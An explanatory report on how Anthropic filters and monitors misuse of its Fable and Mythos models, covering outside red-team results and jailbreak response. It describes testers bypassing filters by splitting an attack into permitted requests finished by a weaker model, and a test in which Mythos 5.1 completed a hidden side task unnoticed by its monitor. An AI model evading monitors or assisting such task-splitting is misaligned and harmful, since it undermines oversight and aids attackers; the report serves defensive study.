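By September 2026, Anthropic used the same two-stage design for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1. A probe escalates any exchange that appears to concern cybersecurity, and a trained language model then helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic reports that the filters caught essentially all the harmful examples in its coverage test. They also blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5's filters, though more than Opus 5's. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more.

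The attacks by outside firms are more informative about rare misses. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use queries and none of 100 harmful ones, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate for harmful queries is 3%. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 alone never produced a complete working attack, though this result is consistent with a rate of up to one success per 25 hours of such work. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how one works. Four of those sessions produced a working attack after a weaker model filled in the missing steps.

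Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would make these cases less serious. The cases still show a limit of layering, because a second filter that judged each conversation by the same policy would probably have passed the requests too.

### After a miss

A company can also look afterwards for attacks that got through its filters. Monitoring can use a lower threshold than a filter because a flag leads to a review instead of a refusal. It can also combine evidence from many messages. With the middle setting in the example above, an ordinary user who sends 20 messages has about a 1% chance of getting at least one flag and a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting two or more. Someone who sends 20 harmful messages should get about 19 flags. Counting flags by account makes rare attackers much easier to identify, although a virologist may also be flagged every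 day.

Monitoring requires a company to store conversations, so all users give up some privacy. When the company learns of a new jailbreak, it can search the stored conversations for earlier uses and close the accounts involved. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

Monitors also miss things. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could complete a hidden side task without being noticed by Opus 4.8, which Anthropic now uses for its main offline monitoring. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it answered without written reasoning and 13.9% when it reasoned first. The test covered a model's own misconduct, so it doesn't give the miss rate for harmful users, but it makes near-perfect monitoring seem unlikely.

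The value of monitoring depends on how many exchanges the harm requires. Suppose reviewers have an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful exchange that the filter missed. A project that takes 30 such exchanges has a 4% chance of escaping notice, while a single question has a 90% chance. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert building a weapon of mass destruction would need reliable answers to many questions. If so, a ban could stop the project, provided the review happens before the attacker has finished.

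Fast patching limits how many people can use a known jailbreak. If a published technique produces 200 harmful answers a day and the company fixes it in two days, it produces 400 in total. If the company first takes ten days to notice the technique, the total is 2,400. After the June suspension, Anthropic announced a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It also promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak.

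Someone first has to decide whether a report describes a real failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, reviewers can raise a jailbreak's calculated rating, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. A company still has discretion over the scores used to calculate the rating.

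None of these measures can take back an answer or a private record that has already reached someone. An attacker can save instructions and share them after the company has closed the account and fixed the filter.
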